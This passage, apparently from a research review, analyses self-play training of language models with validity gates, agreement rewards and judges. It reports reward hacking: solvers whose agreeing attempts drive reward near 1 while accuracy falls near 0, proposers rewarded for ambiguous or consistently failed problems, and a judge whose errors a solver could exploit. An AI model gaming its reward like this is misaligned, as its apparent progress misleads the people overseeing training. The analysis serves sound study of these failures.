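On Python, every version with the gate learned, while every version without it failed almost completely. The failures extended to two other tests, one on predicting a program's input and one on writing code.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, they converged on the same wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, the agreement reward was close to 1 and accuracy on the same training problems was close to 0. With the gate on, the reward and accuracy stayed close to each other.

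Rewards based on Python's true output failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs with no definite output. For example, a program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time it runs, so even a perfect solver can't reliably predict the result. The proposer's reward formula, as Pu and colleagues give it, encourages such programs because it gives the maximum reward when every attempt fails, whereas Absolute Zero gives none. Pu and colleagues did not report a run with Absolute Zero's rule but no gate, so they may have overstated how badly rewards work without the gate.

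In the artificial language, which rules out ambiguous outputs, solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy even without the gate, while solvers trained on agreement fell below theirs.

### A proposer that knows the answers

Surprisingly, the collapse was faster when the proposer had access to true outputs. In runs without the gate, where the solver was rewarded for agreement, the solver's attempts converged on wrong answers in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used Python's output than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that a proposer with true outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, and that a solver most easily learns to agree on such programs.

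The reward formula suggests another explanation. If the solver gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts, a proposer judged against Python's output earns the maximum reward of 1, so it learns to write more problems that the solver consistently gets wrong. A proposer judged against its own claimed output may earn nothing for the same problem, because it shares the solver's weights and may claim the same wrong answer.

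The evidence for the paradox is limited to a comparison of two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the version that gave the proposer true outputs ended at 0.38 and the version without them at 0.18, so the true outputs seem to have limited the damage there.

### How much can leak through the gate?

Pu and colleagues also tested partly open gates on Python, rewarding the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own claims. Valid programs always entered the pool, and each invalid program entered with a probability called the leak rate.

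At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate problems of the same type was 0.668, close to the 0.674 reached with a strict gate. That accuracy was 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% and fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test was 0.329 at a leak rate of 40%, compared with 0.619 for a strict gate. Because 0.329 was slightly above the starting value of 0.313, anyone who watched only that average could have missed the collapse.

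Invalid programs may explain why the training measures separated so early. Attempts can agree on the output of an invalid program, but none of them can be correct, so each such program widens the gap even if the solver is just as good on valid ones. The share of admitted programs that are invalid is also higher than the leak rate. If nine in ten proposed programs are invalid, a leak rate of 5% makes 31% of the admitted programs invalid, and a leak rate of 40% makes 78% invalid.

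Pu and colleagues compare the collapse with a theorem by Rad and colleagues, under which a noisy verifier reverses learning only when it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. By analogy, a leaky gate should be safe at any leak rate below 100%. They attribute the collapse below that rate to feedback, because invalid problems also change what the proposer writes next. The analogy is loose because the theorem assumes fixed error rates, but when agreement is the reward, the errors change with the model.

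Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. But a run with a 5% leak from the start scored 0.668, which is hard to reconcile with 0.481. If the same leak rate can give such different results, single runs can't locate the threshold precisely.

A strict gate doesn't guarantee continued progress either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while the solver reused stored problems, and stopped rising around step 440.

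### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

On Python, the gate clearly had a larger effect than true rewards. The result was 0.67 with the gate and almost zero without it, while true rewards added at most 0.04 once the gate was on. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The results support the narrower claim that problems need definite answers before any reward can work.

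In the artificial language, ungated runs collapsed when the solver was rewarded for agreement but not when it got a true reward. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a gate, because its expressions can't have ambiguous values. That is reasonable, but it also means that once problems have definite answers, a true reward can keep training stable without a separate filter and an agreement reward can't. The gains in this language with the gate on are also uncertain. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the highest was only 0.10 above the score before training.

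The claim that a gate is sufficient conflicts with the results of Shafayat and colleagues. Their human-written problems had definite answers and would have passed almost any validity check, yet training on agreement still collapsed. The length of the runs may explain the difference. The solver in Pu and colleagues' experiments made at most about 90,000 attempts (128 per step for up to 700 steps), while the model in Shafayat and colleagues' study had made over 200,000 by step 400, when its accuracy on DAPO was near its peak. A gated run on agreement might also collapse if it continued long enough. The Python problems may also have been easier, which would make the majority answer right more often.

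The gate is also an outside check, because it runs each program in Python. Even in the training runs where both rewards came from the model's own answers, Python removed the problems without a definite answer. R-Zero has no equivalent for questions in ordinary language, and its agreement filter can't tell an ambiguous question from a hard one. Unlike the gate, a proof checker such as Lean also determines whether each attempt is correct.

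All these runs used the same 4-billion-parameter model and short programs or expressions. Larger models might share fewer mistakes on such simple tasks, but their proposers might also write problems whose lack of a definite answer is harder to detect, such as a program that gives the same output twice and a different one the third time.

### Adding information from outside

Three methods build on R-Zero by adding outside information. The table shows their gains for solvers that start from Qwen3-4B-Base. The gains were measured on different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

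| Method | What it adds | What counts as correct for generated questions | Gain over R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | Human questions with answers | Majority answer | 2.5 points |
| Several solvers | A model from another family | Majority answer | 1.3 points on competition mathematics, −0.6 on GSM8K |
| J-Zero | A model that scores answers | The scores | 4.7 points |

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The proposer sees up to five of these questions as examples, and the solver trains on both human and generated questions of medium difficulty. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% over nine benchmarks with 1% of the data and 50.7% with 5%. R-Zero averaged 48.2%, and a model trained on the whole collection averaged 54.3%.

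At 8 billion parameters, R-Few scored 56.7% using 5% of the data, slightly above the 56.0% of the model trained on all of it. But the lead comes entirely from the AMC benchmark, and over the other eight benchmarks the model trained on all the data was very slightly ahead.

The human examples also kept the proposer's questions from drifting. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from better questions and how much from the correct answers to the human questions.

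Huang and colleagues also trained their 4-billion-parameter model on human-labeled problems after R-Zero. It scored 51.3%, compared with 49.0% when trained on the labeled problems alone.

Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, instead give the proposer an extra reward when different solvers disagree. They use three solvers: an R-Zero solver at two levels of randomness, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each solver answers a question ten times. The extra reward is 0 if the solvers' most common answers all agree, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all three differ, and it counts for half as much as the uncertainty term.

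This reward can reveal a shared mistake without correcting it. Suppose both versions of the R-Zero solver always answer 26 to the primes problem, and the Llama model always answers 25. The disagreement raises the proposer's reward, but 26 still wins the vote by 20 to 10, so the proposer learns to write more questions that the trainer will label wrongly. Different models are also likely to disagree about questions that have no definite answer.

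The reported gain of 1.3 points may come at least partly from extra training rather than the new reward, because Selvendran and Zhang compared a solver from R-Zero's first round with one trained for an additional round using their reward. They ran only one such round, so their results can't show whether disagreement prevents the later decline.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a judge, a reward model that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, and the solver trains on the questions where its scores vary the most. If the scores were only 0 or 1, the proposer's reward would be 1 − p-hat and the spread of the solver's scores would be σ. Unlike a vote, a judge can give a low score to an answer that every attempt agrees on. The solver can also train on tasks that don't have one correct answer, such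 as creative writing.

Chu and colleagues also train the judge in each round, using pairs of answers in which one is expected to be better. In some pairs, the solver's answer is expected to be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions. In the others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks is expected to be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the expected ranking for 87.9% of the solver-proposer pairs in the first round and about 66% in later rounds. For the subtask pairs, it agreed on only 21.1% in the first round and 70% to 80% in later rounds. The judge therefore trained on many wrong preferences early on.

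J-Zero's average score on tasks with checkable answers kept rising for ten rounds and reached 54.4%, while R-Zero peaked at 49.6% after two rounds. J-Zero scored 52.7% with a fixed judge, so about two thirds of its lead over R-Zero did not depend on training the judge. Training the judge mattered more on open-ended tasks, where J-Zero scored 20.8% with a trained judge and 16.4% with a fixed one, compared with 12.7% for R-Zero.

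J-Zero's judge starts as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice the size of the solver. Its earlier training on preferences supplies outside information about what a good answer looks like, although Chu and colleagues describe the method as using no data. The judge can also make mistakes that a solver could learn to exploit. J-Zero's scores did not fall over ten rounds, but those rounds contained only 150 solver steps in total.
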